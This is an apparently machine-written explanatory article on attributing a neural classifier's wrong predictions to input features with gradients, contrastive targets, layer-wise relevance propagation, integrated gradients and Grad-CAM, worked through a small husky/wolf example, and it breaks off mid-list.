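# Tracing a neural network's wrong predictions back to their causes with gradients and relevance scores

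## How a prediction error is computed and sent back through a network

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into categories. It does this using many numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to fit examples. A classifier may mistakenly label a photograph of a husky "wolf". Researchers use error tracing techniques to look for what caused such a mistake in the input, the network or the training examples. Many of these techniques build on backpropagation, a calculation that developers run repeatedly while training a network and can run once more, after training, on a single wrong answer.

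*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation tools for networks with many layers, lists misclassified test cases among the things that model developers struggle to understand. For example, a developer may have a photograph, the wrong label the network gave it and perhaps several million weights, but cannot tell from these which part of the photograph caused the error.

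### From an input to a loss

The input to the network is a list of numbers, written x. For a grey-scale picture, x has one number per pixel. The network processes the list in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and usually passes the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are written h.

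The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit and written z, for each possible answer. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), a single layer needs 12 weights and 3 biases even to classify an image of two by two pixels as one of three animals.

Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so they do not yet work as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides by the total, which makes them sum to one:

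p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the answer with the largest logit also gets the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. Language models also apply softmax at the end, using one logit for each word or word fragment in their vocabulary.

To say how wrong a prediction is, one needs the correct answer. The usual way to write it down is a one-hot vector y, a list with a 1 in the place of the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss compares the two lists:

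L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k = −log p_correct

The zeros in y remove every term but one, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. As *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, the loss never reaches zero while the logits are finite, and it would be infinite if the correct answer had a probability of exactly zero.

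The loss is a matter of degree, so even a correct prediction has a loss of 0.51 if the network gave it a probability of 0.6. Computing the loss requires the correct answer, which a developer has for a labelled test set but often lacks for a system in use.

### The error signal at the logits

The error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to some quantity in the network: how fast the loss rises when that quantity rises a little and everything else upstream of it stays put. At the logits it takes a very simple form. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

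L = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_correct

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, z_j. The first term gives exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the softmax probability p_j again. The second gives 1 if j is the correct answer and 0 if it is not, which is y_j. So

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j

The signal at each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. An appendix to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives the same formula in more steps, differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities and then the probabilities with respect to the logits. The probabilities in the denominators cancel, leaving only this difference.

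The error signal's entry for the correct answer is negative, since raising that logit lowers the loss, and the entries for all wrong answers are positive. The entries sum to zero. Their size depends on how wrong the prediction was. If the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, that answer's entry is close to +1 and the correct answer's is close to −1. If the network confidently predicts the correct answer, every entry is close to 0 and almost no signal is sent back.

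### Passing the signal back

The rest is the chain rule from calculus. If a hidden unit affects the loss only through the logits, then its effect on the loss is its effect on each logit times that logit's effect on the loss, added up over the logits. For a weighted sum, the effect of a unit on a logit is just the weight between them:

∂L/∂h_i = Σ_j w_ji · ∂L/∂z_j

At a ReLU, the signal passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative, because a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. Applying this rule and the previous one layer by layer carries the signal from the output back to the input. Each layer needs only the signal from the layer after it, so a single backward pass covers every unit without working out any route twice.

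Backpropagation is best known as a training method. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the actual and the desired output. Training needs a derivative for each weight, which is computed with one further multiplication of the signal at the unit where the weight ends by the value of the unit where it starts.

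Each layer therefore produces two derivatives on the way back: one for its own weights, which the training step uses to update them, and one for its input, which goes to the layer before. *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Wesselink, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations for both in ordinary layered networks, which Wesselink and colleagues checked with a computer algebra system. The paper's code also computes the input derivative for the first layer, although no earlier layer receives it and the weight update doesn't use it.

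Diagnosis starts with that leftover quantity. Training uses the error signal to change the weights while the examples stay fixed. Diagnosis reads the same signal at the input instead, to see how the loss would respond if the input changed and the weights did not.

### A husky that comes out as a wolf

A network small enough to compute by hand shows every step. It has two input features, ear shape (x1) and snow in the background (x2), where a larger x1 means clearer husky ears and a larger x2 means more snow. Each feature has one hidden unit, and there are two possible answers:

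h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2)

z_wolf = h1 + h2, z_husky = 2·h1

Pointed ears count towards both animals, twice as much for the husky. Snow counts only towards the wolf. The photograph has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the correct answer is husky.

In the forward pass, both inputs are positive, so h1 = 1 and h2 = 2. The logits are z_wolf = 3 and z_husky = 2. Softmax gives e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.731 for wolf and 0.269 for husky. The network predicts "wolf", and the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

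In the backward pass, the signal at each logit is p − y. For wolf that is 0.731 − 0 = 0.731, and for husky it is 0.269 − 1 = −0.731. The ear unit h1 feeds the wolf logit with weight 1 and the husky logit with weight 2, so its signal is 1 × 0.731 + 2 × (−0.731) = −0.731. The snow unit h2 feeds only the wolf logit, with weight 1, so its signal is 1 × 0.731 = 0.731. Both ReLUs had positive inputs, so they pass the signal back unchanged.

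| Quantity | Value going forward | Error signal coming back |
|---|---|---|
| z_wolf | 3 | 0.731 |
| z_husky | 2 | −0.731 |
| h1 (ears) | 1 | −0.731 |
| h2 (snow) | 2 | 0.731 |
| x1 (ears) | 1 | −0.731 |
| x2 (snow) | 2 | 0.731 |

The last two rows form the input gradient of the loss, (−0.731, 0.731). More snow would increase the loss, and clearer ears would reduce it. Raising the snow from 2 to 2.1 and running the network again increases the loss from 1.313 to 1.387, a rise of 0.074, close to the 0.073 the gradient predicts. Raising the ear feature from 1 to 1.1 instead lowers the loss to 1.241.

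The agreement holds only for small steps. Halving the snow value from 2 to 1 makes the two logits equal and lowers the loss by 0.620, while the gradient predicts a drop of 0.731. The two figures differ because the gradient is the slope of the loss at the starting point, and that slope changes as the snow value falls.

Training would use the same signal to change the weights. The derivatives for the output weights are the signals at the logits times the hidden values, which gives (0.731, 1.462) for the two weights into the wolf logit and (−0.731, −1.462) for the two into the husky logit. Suppose a training step changes only these four weights, each by a tenth of its derivative in the direction that lowers the loss. The probability of husky then rises from 0.269 to 0.433. Part of this gain comes from the weight between snow and husky, which rises from zero to 0.146. The step therefore lowers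 the loss partly by letting snow count as evidence for a husky, which a developer is unlikely to want. The fall in the loss alone doesn't reveal this problem, but the input gradient at least shows that the role of snow is worth investigating.

### From gradients to pictures

Researchers used derivatives with respect to the input to explain single predictions before the current generation of deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of a class probability at that input. With two classes, the sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in the corresponding feature raises or lowers that probability, and the size shows how strongly. They applied the idea to several kinds of classifier other than neural networks.

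In one test, Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier that sorted handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels into twos and eights. Drawn as an image, the gradient for a two showed which strokes to add and which to remove to turn it into an eight. One of the "twos" was a dash included in the data by mistake, and its gradient still showed which parts to add and remove. Baehrens and colleagues stated that their method explained the label the classifier gave, not the prediction error, so it did not use the correct answer. They also noted that no gradient can explain a prediction where the probability is flat, because the gradient is zero there even if the feature clearly decides the class.

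In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied input gradients to a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They reasoned that if a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network computes a more complicated function, but a weighted sum plus a constant can approximate the class score near any given image. The weights in this approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. For each pixel, the researchers kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. Images of this general kind, with scores laid over the input as colours or brightness, are now mostly called heatmaps.

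Taking absolute values of the gradient in the husky example would give the ears and the snow the same brightness and hide that they push the loss in opposite directions.

To show that the maps carried information, Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects. They turned each map into a box around the object and entered a public competition. With five guesses allowed per image, their method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The winning system had been trained to locate objects, whereas their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. The bright pixels therefore did tend to lie on or near the object, but this does not show that the maps explain mistakes. The maps in the paper were for the network's top-ranked class. That class was wrong for 39.7% of validation images, but the researchers did not study those cases separately.

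Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, chose photographs whose correct label was not among the network's top five predictions. For each photograph, they mapped the pixels relevant to the label the network had chosen and those relevant to the correct label, then compared the two maps to guess where the recognition had gone wrong. To make the maps, they combined gradients from darkened copies of the image, because they had found that the plain gradient often missed relevant pixels.

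By then researchers were already making different choices about the same basic calculation, and three questions run through everything that has followed.

- What should one trace? The worked example traced the loss, Simonyan and colleagues a logit and Baehrens and colleagues a probability, and these can rank the same features differently.
- How should one divide the traced amount among the features? The two entries of the husky gradient add up to zero, while the loss is 1.313, so slopes alone do not share out the error.
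- Is a highlighted feature a cause of the error, in the sense that changing it and running the network again would make the error go away?

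## Which output to trace: the predicted class, the true class, the loss or the difference

A backward pass must start from a single number. When a network has labelled a husky "wolf", a developer can choose from at least four: the logit of the wrong answer, the logit of the correct answer, the loss, and the contrast. The contrast is the wrong answer's logit minus the correct answer's, so it is positive whenever the wrong answer has the higher logit. The chosen number is the target of the attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributes to that target.

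In the small husky network, the wolf logit is h1 + h2 and the husky logit is 2·h1, where h1 responds to ears and h2 to snow. The gradients of the four targets are easy to work out:

| Target | Question it suits | Gradient (ears, snow) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, z_wolf | What raises the score of the answer the network gave? | (1, 1) |
| True class, z_husky | What raises the score of the correct answer? | (2, 0) |
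| Loss | What makes the prediction worse, counting every wrong answer? | (−0.731, 0.731) |
| Contrast, z_wolf − z_husky | What makes the network prefer this wrong answer to the correct one? | (−1, 1) |

The gradient of the wolf logit makes the ears and the snow look equally important. This is accurate for the wolf logit but misleading about the mistake, because clearer ears raise the husky logit twice as much as they raise the wolf logit. The gradient of the husky logit gives the snow no importance. Only the gradients of the loss and of the difference between the two logits show that the snow pushed the network towards the wrong class while the ears favoured the correct one.

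The contrast also matches how people usually ask for explanations. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) draws on social science research showing that people rarely want every cause of an event. They want to know "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is an alternative called the foil. For a classification error, the fact is the wrong answer and the foil is the correct one. If the last layer computes weighted sums, the weights for the contrast are the wolf weights minus the husky weights, so a unit that feeds both logits with the same weight contributes nothing to it.

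The choice of foil, the class against which the predicted class is compared, can change the result greatly. Jacovi and colleagues studied a language classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed from the network's internal representation the information that all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. On a scale from −1 to 1, this lowered the network's preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433, but over "contradicts" by only 0.006. When diagnosing an error, the developer doesn't have to guess the foil, because it is the correct class.

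### How the loss relates to the contrast

The loss and the contrast gave the same pattern in the table, and a short derivation shows why. The loss is L = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_true. Differentiating it with respect to the input gives

∇L = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_true

The probabilities p_k sum to 1, so ∇z_true equals Σ_k p_k ∇z_true and can move inside the sum. The term for the correct answer then compares a logit with itself and vanishes, which leaves only the wrong answers:

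∇L = Σ_{k≠true} p_k ∇(z_k − z_true)

The input gradient of the loss is therefore a sum of contrast gradients, one for each wrong answer, weighted by the network's probability for that answer. The husky network has only one wrong answer, so its loss gradient is 0.731 times (−1, 1).

With more answers, the two targets can disagree. Suppose the network also has a coyote logit, 4·h1 − 1.5, which depends strongly on pointed ears. For the same photograph it equals 2.5, and the probabilities become 0.506 for wolf, 0.307 for coyote and 0.186 for husky. The contrast between wolf and husky still has the gradient (−1, 1). The contrast between coyote and husky has the gradient (2, 0), so the loss gradient is

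0.506 × (−1, 1) + 0.307 × (2, 0) = (0.108, 0.506)

Clearer ears now increase the loss, because they raise the probability of coyote more than they lower the probability of wolf. A developer who wants to know why the network predicted "wolf" instead of the true class should trace the difference between those two classes' scores. Tracing the loss better captures everything that keeps the network from the correct answer, but it can combine confusions with several classes in one map.

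The weights in the sum add up to 1 − p_true, so the signal shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. For a misclassified input, the weights total at least one half, because some wrong class has at least as much probability as the correct one.

This fading does little harm to the study of a single mistake, but it matters when researchers compare gradients across many examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran into it while searching for the training documents that had taught a language model a particular fact. The words that state the fact are often words that the trained model already predicts confidently, so their loss gradients nearly disappear. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds of the correct answer:

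L_nlo = −log(p_true / (1 − p_true))

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the fading factor:

∇L = (1 − p_true) ∇L_nlo

Dividing the weights p_k by 1 − p_true makes them sum to 1. The log-odds gradient is therefore a weighted average of the contrast gradients, and it does not shrink merely because the network is confident. With two possible answers, the negative log-odds equals the contrast. For example, log(0.731 / 0.269) is 1, the same as 3 − 2. In one of the experiments with invented facts, this change to the loss raised the share of supporting documents that the search found from 1% to 35%.

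For one gradient at one input, the change makes no difference to the pattern of the map. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a similar link between the loss and the probability of the correct answer:

∇L = −(1 / p_true) ∇p_true

For a given input, tracing the loss, the log-odds or the probability of the correct answer ranks the features in the same order by absolute size. The resulting maps differ in overall scale, and sometimes in sign.

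### Why a single logit can mislead

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this familiar property to argue against tracing one logit. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged for every input, so the predictions stay the same. But it also adds ∇g to the gradient of each logit, and g can be any function of the input.

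The husky network shows how bad this can be. Subtract h2, the snow unit, from both logits:

z_wolf = h1, z_husky = 2·h1 − h2

For the photograph, the logits are now 1 and 0 instead of 3 and 2. The probability of wolf is still 0.731, and snow still tips the decision. But the gradient of the wolf logit is now (1, 0), so a heatmap of that logit would show no contribution from snow. The contrast and its gradient, (−1, 1), are unchanged because g cancels in the subtraction. The gradient of the loss is also unchanged, since it is made up of contrasts.

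*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) made a simpler form of the argument, noting that a unit feeding every logit equally has no effect on the softmax output. It proposed subtracting a unit's average weight over all classes from each of that unit's weights. In the husky network, this gives the wolf logit weights of −0.5 for ears and 0.5 for snow, whether or not h2 is subtracted first.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an image classifier. They added up the values in the upper left corner of the last layer that still keeps the rough layout of the picture, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. This left the network's output probabilities unchanged. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the patterns in a late layer into a coarse map. When Grad-CAM traced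 a logit, the maps for a football and a dog moved to the upper left corner, where neither object was, but they stayed in place when it traced the probability after the softmax.

The network ignores the highlighted corner when it decides, so the error is entirely in the map. Someone reading the map might wrongly conclude that the network had learned a spurious feature, such as a watermark that goes with a label in the training data. Lerma and Lucas showed that further training would not remove the added term, because the loss has zero gradient with respect to it. They suggested that an attacker could use the trick to undermine confidence in a published model, and that similar terms might arise by accident in ordinary training.

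Later papers found the same weakness in class activation maps, a family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) showed that adding the same constant to a feature's weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities but can make that feature dominate the map. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposed maps based on contrasts between classes, so that such a constant would not affect the map.

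A single logit's gradient can be arbitrary, yet such gradients often produce sensible pictures in ordinary networks. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that a logit also acts as an implicit estimate of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show what makes the picture look more like a typical wolf, which is different from what makes the network classify it as "wolf" rather than "husky". To test the idea, they trained one network to make these implicit estimates fit the data better and another to make them fit worse. They then blanked out the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The gradients of the network with better estimates identified dispensable pixels better than those of a normally trained network, and the gradients of the network with worse estimates did worst. However, the network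 with worse estimates was the more accurate of the two altered networks, at 74.9% against 72.2%, so the quality of the maps was not simply a by-product of classifying well.

Two networks with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret imagined adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope can change by as much as m·ε for each input feature. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the ripple changes the husky's loss of 1.313 by no more than 0.001, yet it can add or subtract as much as 1 from slopes of 0.731 and so reverse their signs. Contrasts have the same weakness, since they are also smooth functions to which one could add a ripple. Tracing a difference removes what the logits have in common, but the slope at one point may still not represent the surrounding region.

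### Before or after the softmax

Despite these arguments, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes logit gradients as the more common choice in research on explanations. Convenience may be part of the reason. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, noted that classifiers written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits. Popular explanation tools therefore often trace logits, even with methods designed for probabilities.

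Gradients taken after the softmax also become very small when its output is close to 0 or 1, because the output then barely responds to small changes in the logits. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs with missing parts, traces the predicted class's logit rather than a cross-entropy loss that treats the predicted class as the correct label. If a network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a husky, the loss gradient at the "wolf" logit has a size of about 0.01 when the loss is computed with the label "wolf", and 0.99 when it is computed with the label "husky". A developer who has the correct label does not face this problem with mistakes. Without that label, the developer cannot compute the true loss or the contrast with the true class.

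Whether to trace logits or probabilities also depends on how a method uses gradients. Lerma and Lucas, who compared scores before and after the softmax, recommended logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. They preferred probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, since the gradient will be usable at some points on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports the second recommendation. Switching its path method from probabilities to logits lowered the quality score of the attribution maps in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.129 on average.

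Wang and Wang made the most direct comparison between single logits and contrasts. They took the map for one class and subtracted the maps for all other classes, weighting each by its share of the remaining probability. For plain gradients, this weighted contrast is the gradient of the class's log-odds, and they proved that it is proportional to the gradient of the class probability.

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a bird classifier mistook a photograph of a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving the fulmar a probability of 0.731 and the albatross only 0.221. Grad-CAM maps of the two logits both highlighted the bird, which did little to explain the confusion. Wang and Wang then blurred the areas that each map marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have raised that class's probability. The probability fell below 0.05 when they used the map from the logit, but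 rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted contrast, enough to correct the error.

They ran a similar test on many images, keeping only the areas that a map marked as favouring the second most likely class. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, that class started with 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Its share rose to 41% with logit maps and 78% with weighted contrasts. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and found rises to 46% and 76% respectively.

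Eriksson and colleagues were more cautious about what the results prove. The test measures changes in probability, which favours maps that trace a probability over maps that trace a logit. It also covered only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On the remaining images, where one class dominated, the areas that favoured the top class were almost the same with either method. Eriksson and colleagues attributed this partly to the many other classes cancelling one another out in the weighted average. They added that comparing the correct class with the wrongly predicted one could still be useful after a misclassification, even when the network was nearly certain. The simple contrast makes this comparison by starting with +1 at the wrong class's logit and −1 at the correct class's, so it doesn't fade as confidence rises or include the other classes. *Contrastive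 Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) similarly used Grad-CAM to explain why a network predicted one class rather than another.

Wang and Wang consider that leaving out the other classes loses information. In one of their examples, a bird's head supported the most likely species but supported the third most likely even more, which a contrast between the top two could not reveal. When an error involves several plausible answers, a developer can compute a separate contrast for each, using one backward pass per contrast.

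### A test in which the loss came off worse

One experiment seems to favour a single class score over the loss. *Explaining Failure* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) studies filters, the small pattern detectors in convolutional networks that scan an image for features such as edges, fur or wheels. The paper mainly compares a filter's activity on a misclassified image with its usual activity on training images, but the researchers first needed a way to rank filters by importance.

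For each image in a large validation set, they ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and switched them off 16 at a time, starting with the most important. They then measured the area under each curve of the network's accuracy. A small area means that accuracy fell early, so the highest-ranked filters were ones the network needed.

Three of the rankings multiplied each filter's activation by a gradient and differed only in the target and in whether they kept the sign:

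| Ranking | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient, absolute value | 0.132 | 0.629 |
| Class-score gradient, absolute value | 0.052 | 0.392 |
| Class-score gradient, sign kept | 0.042 | 0.146 |

Hartley and colleagues concluded that it is important to start from the class score rather than the loss. The figures show a large gap between the two, but it is hard to interpret because they described the class score as the softmax score. If they literally used the softmax score, the two absolute rankings would be identical for any one image, because under Lerma and Lucas's formula the gradients of the loss and of the true class's probability differ only by a constant factor.

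Another result in the paper suggests that the experiment probably compared the true class's logit with the loss. Hartley and colleagues combined each image's filter scores into a single number and compared it with the network's outputs. For VGG16, its rank correlation was 0.998 with the logits and 0.782 with the probabilities, as one would expect if the gradients came from the logit. ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, gave a similar result. If the experiment did compare these two outputs, the logit performed clearly better than the loss.

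However, it won at a task that differs from diagnosing errors. In the test, a ranking scores well if it finds filters whose removal destroys correct answers, and the score is an average over the whole validation set, including the many images the network classifies correctly. Explaining a mistake requires finding the filters whose removal would restore the correct answer. A ranking that put those filters first would raise accuracy at the start of the test and therefore score worse.

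Taking absolute values makes the loss-based ranking even worse. It ranks a filter that strongly favours a wrong answer next to one that strongly favours the correct answer, so the test removes both early. Hartley and colleagues saw accuracy rise briefly on ResNet18 for this reason. On that network, keeping the sign improved the class-score ranking by 0.246, slightly more than the 0.237 gained by replacing the loss with the class score. They did not test the loss with its sign kept, so it is unclear how much of the poor result came from using the loss as the target and how much from discarding the sign.

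The result is good evidence for tracing the true class's logit when looking for what supports a correct answer. A comparable test for errors would use only misclassified images, switch off the filters that push towards the wrong answer, and count how many predictions become correct.

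## How the traced amount is divided among the input features

After choosing a target, a developer has to divide it among the input features. In the husky example, the contrast is 1 and its plain gradient is (−1, 1) for ears and snow. These slopes sum to 0, so they cannot be shares of the 1 unit by which the network preferred "wolf". A slope also doesn't measure how much of the feature is present. In a photograph with only a little snow, the snow feature would still have a slope of 1.

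### Gradient times input

The simplest remedy multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. For a target f, the score of feature i is

a_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For the husky photograph, this gives −1 × 1 = −1 for the ears and 1 × 2 = 2 for the snow. The scores sum to 1, which is the contrast. Each score also tells how much the contrast changes when its feature is removed, since setting the snow to zero lowers the contrast by 2 and setting the ears to zero raises it by 1.

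The sum is exact because a ReLU network computes weighted sums as long as no ReLU switches on or off. If the network has no biases, its output is the sum of each input value times its slope. Biases break this equality: a bias of 0.5 on the wolf logit would raise the contrast to 1.5 while the scores stayed at −1 and 2, leaving 0.5 that belongs to no feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that score features for single predictions, describes a variant called FullGrad that adds the contributions of the biases so that the total matches again.

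The equality also fails for the loss, which is not a weighted sum of the logits. Multiplying the loss's slope for each input by that input's value gives −0.731 and 1.462, which sum to 0.731, but the loss is 1.313.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the target one layer at a time. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the target. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. The most common version, the epsilon rule, is

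R_i = Σ_j [h_i w_ji / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j

Here h_i is the value of the lower unit, w_ji is its weight into the upper unit j, z_j is the weighted sum at j, and ε is a small positive number. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. If ε is negligible and the network has no biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

In the husky network, one can treat the contrast as a single output unit that computes h2 − h1. The ear unit contributes −1 and the snow unit 2 to its value of 1, and these contributions are the relevances. The ε in the denominator matters when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because dividing by a sum close to zero would give enormous shares. Adding ε also loses a little relevance. With ε = 0.1, the ears get −0.91 and the snow 1.82, which sum to 0.91 instead of 1.

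LRP and gradient times input agree here for a general reason. Suppose that each unit j in some layer has relevance z_j·g_j, where g_j is the derivative of the target with respect to z_j. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. Substituting it into the rule with ε = 0 cancels z_j:

R_i = h_i · Σ_j w_ji g_j

The sum is the chain rule's formula for the derivative with respect to h_i, so the lower unit's relevance is again its value times this derivative. An active ReLU preserves this pattern because its input and output are equal. An inactive ReLU outputs zero and gets no relevance. Repeating the step down to the input gives each input feature a relevance equal to its value times its gradient.

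Sarpong and Commey show that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input when the network uses ReLU units, has no biases, and applies the same epsilon rule in every layer. The condition on biases depends on the version of the rule. If z_j includes the bias, the two methods still match, but the bias absorbs some relevance and the input scores no longer sum to the target. With other activation functions, or with different rules in different layers, the methods give different scores. For example, the gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes image maps less noisy.

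### Saturation and integrated gradients

A slope is uninformative where the target has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this problem, called saturation, with a network that has one input feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Sundararajan and colleagues counted LRP among the methods that avoid this problem, but the epsilon rule fails on this example too. At x = 2 the hidden ReLU outputs zero, so the output comes entirely from the bias of 1, and x receives no relevance. Similarly, a photograph could contain so much snow that slightly less would make no difference, and a gradient map would then attribute none of the mistake to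 the snow.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

A computer approximates the integral using gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1.

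The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the path changes the target by the sum of each feature's slope times its change, and these changes add up to the whole difference. Completeness also holds when the target is the loss. With no ears and no snow, the husky network gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. The loss rises by 0.620 from this baseline to the photograph, and integrated gradients divides the rise into −0.620 for the ears and 1.240 for the snow.

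Completeness determines the sum of the features' shares but not how that sum is divided. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two features, whose baselines are both 0 and whose real values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one along the whole path. Methods based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory, switch the features from baseline to real value one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders, which gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, and mathematicians have since proved that no method can have every desirable property.

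### What the baseline changes

Integrated gradients explains the difference in a network's output between an input and a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what is explained. For the husky's contrast, the baseline with no ears and no snow gives −1 to the ears and 2 to the snow, the same as gradient times input. If the baseline is instead the same husky without snow, which the network classifies correctly with a contrast of −1, there is a rise of 2 to explain. The snow gets all of it, and the ears get 0 because they are the same in both pictures. This baseline suits a developer who wants to know what turned a correct answer into a wrong one, while the empty baseline also shows that the ears moved the contrast toward the correct answer.

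A poor baseline can leave most of the error unexplained. If the contrast in favor of "wolf" is 1 on the misclassified image and already 0.8 on a black image, integrated gradients with the black image as baseline distributes only the difference of 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the score at the baseline is near zero, and the same check makes sense for a contrast.

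Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how easily a choice of zero point can slip in unnoticed. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed each bias in the first layer to cancel the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where w is the unit's list of weights and m is the shift. The two networks had identical weights and gave the same prediction for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Their plain gradients were also identical. But gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks. In the first network zero meant a black pixel, and in the second it meant a white one.

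The husky network shows the same effect. Suppose the developer records snow as the difference from a usual depth of 2, and the network adds the 2 back through a bias. The photograph now has a snow value of 0. The prediction and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input now gives (−1, 0), so the feature that caused the mistake gets a score of 0.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed the first test because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the smallest pixel value in the data, and that value moved with the shift. They then added a fixed checkered pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. A uniformly black image was no longer equivalent to the old baseline, so the checkers appeared in the map although they had no effect on any prediction. Adding the pattern to the baseline would have restored the original map.

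Sarpong and Commey accept dependence on the baseline, but object when researchers fail to state the baseline or present their map as the only correct one. That seems right, but the shift test is also a reason not to use zero merely because it is a program's default. Even a deliberately chosen black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, because they don't differ from it. A dog's black nose would therefore score zero however much it matters to the network. For images, Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average picture instead.

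### Grad-CAM and its contrastive form

Pixel scores are often too noisy to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, scores coarse regions of the image with the help of a late convolutional layer. Such a layer contains many feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly one filter responds at each place. The method has three steps:

1. Send the target back to this layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
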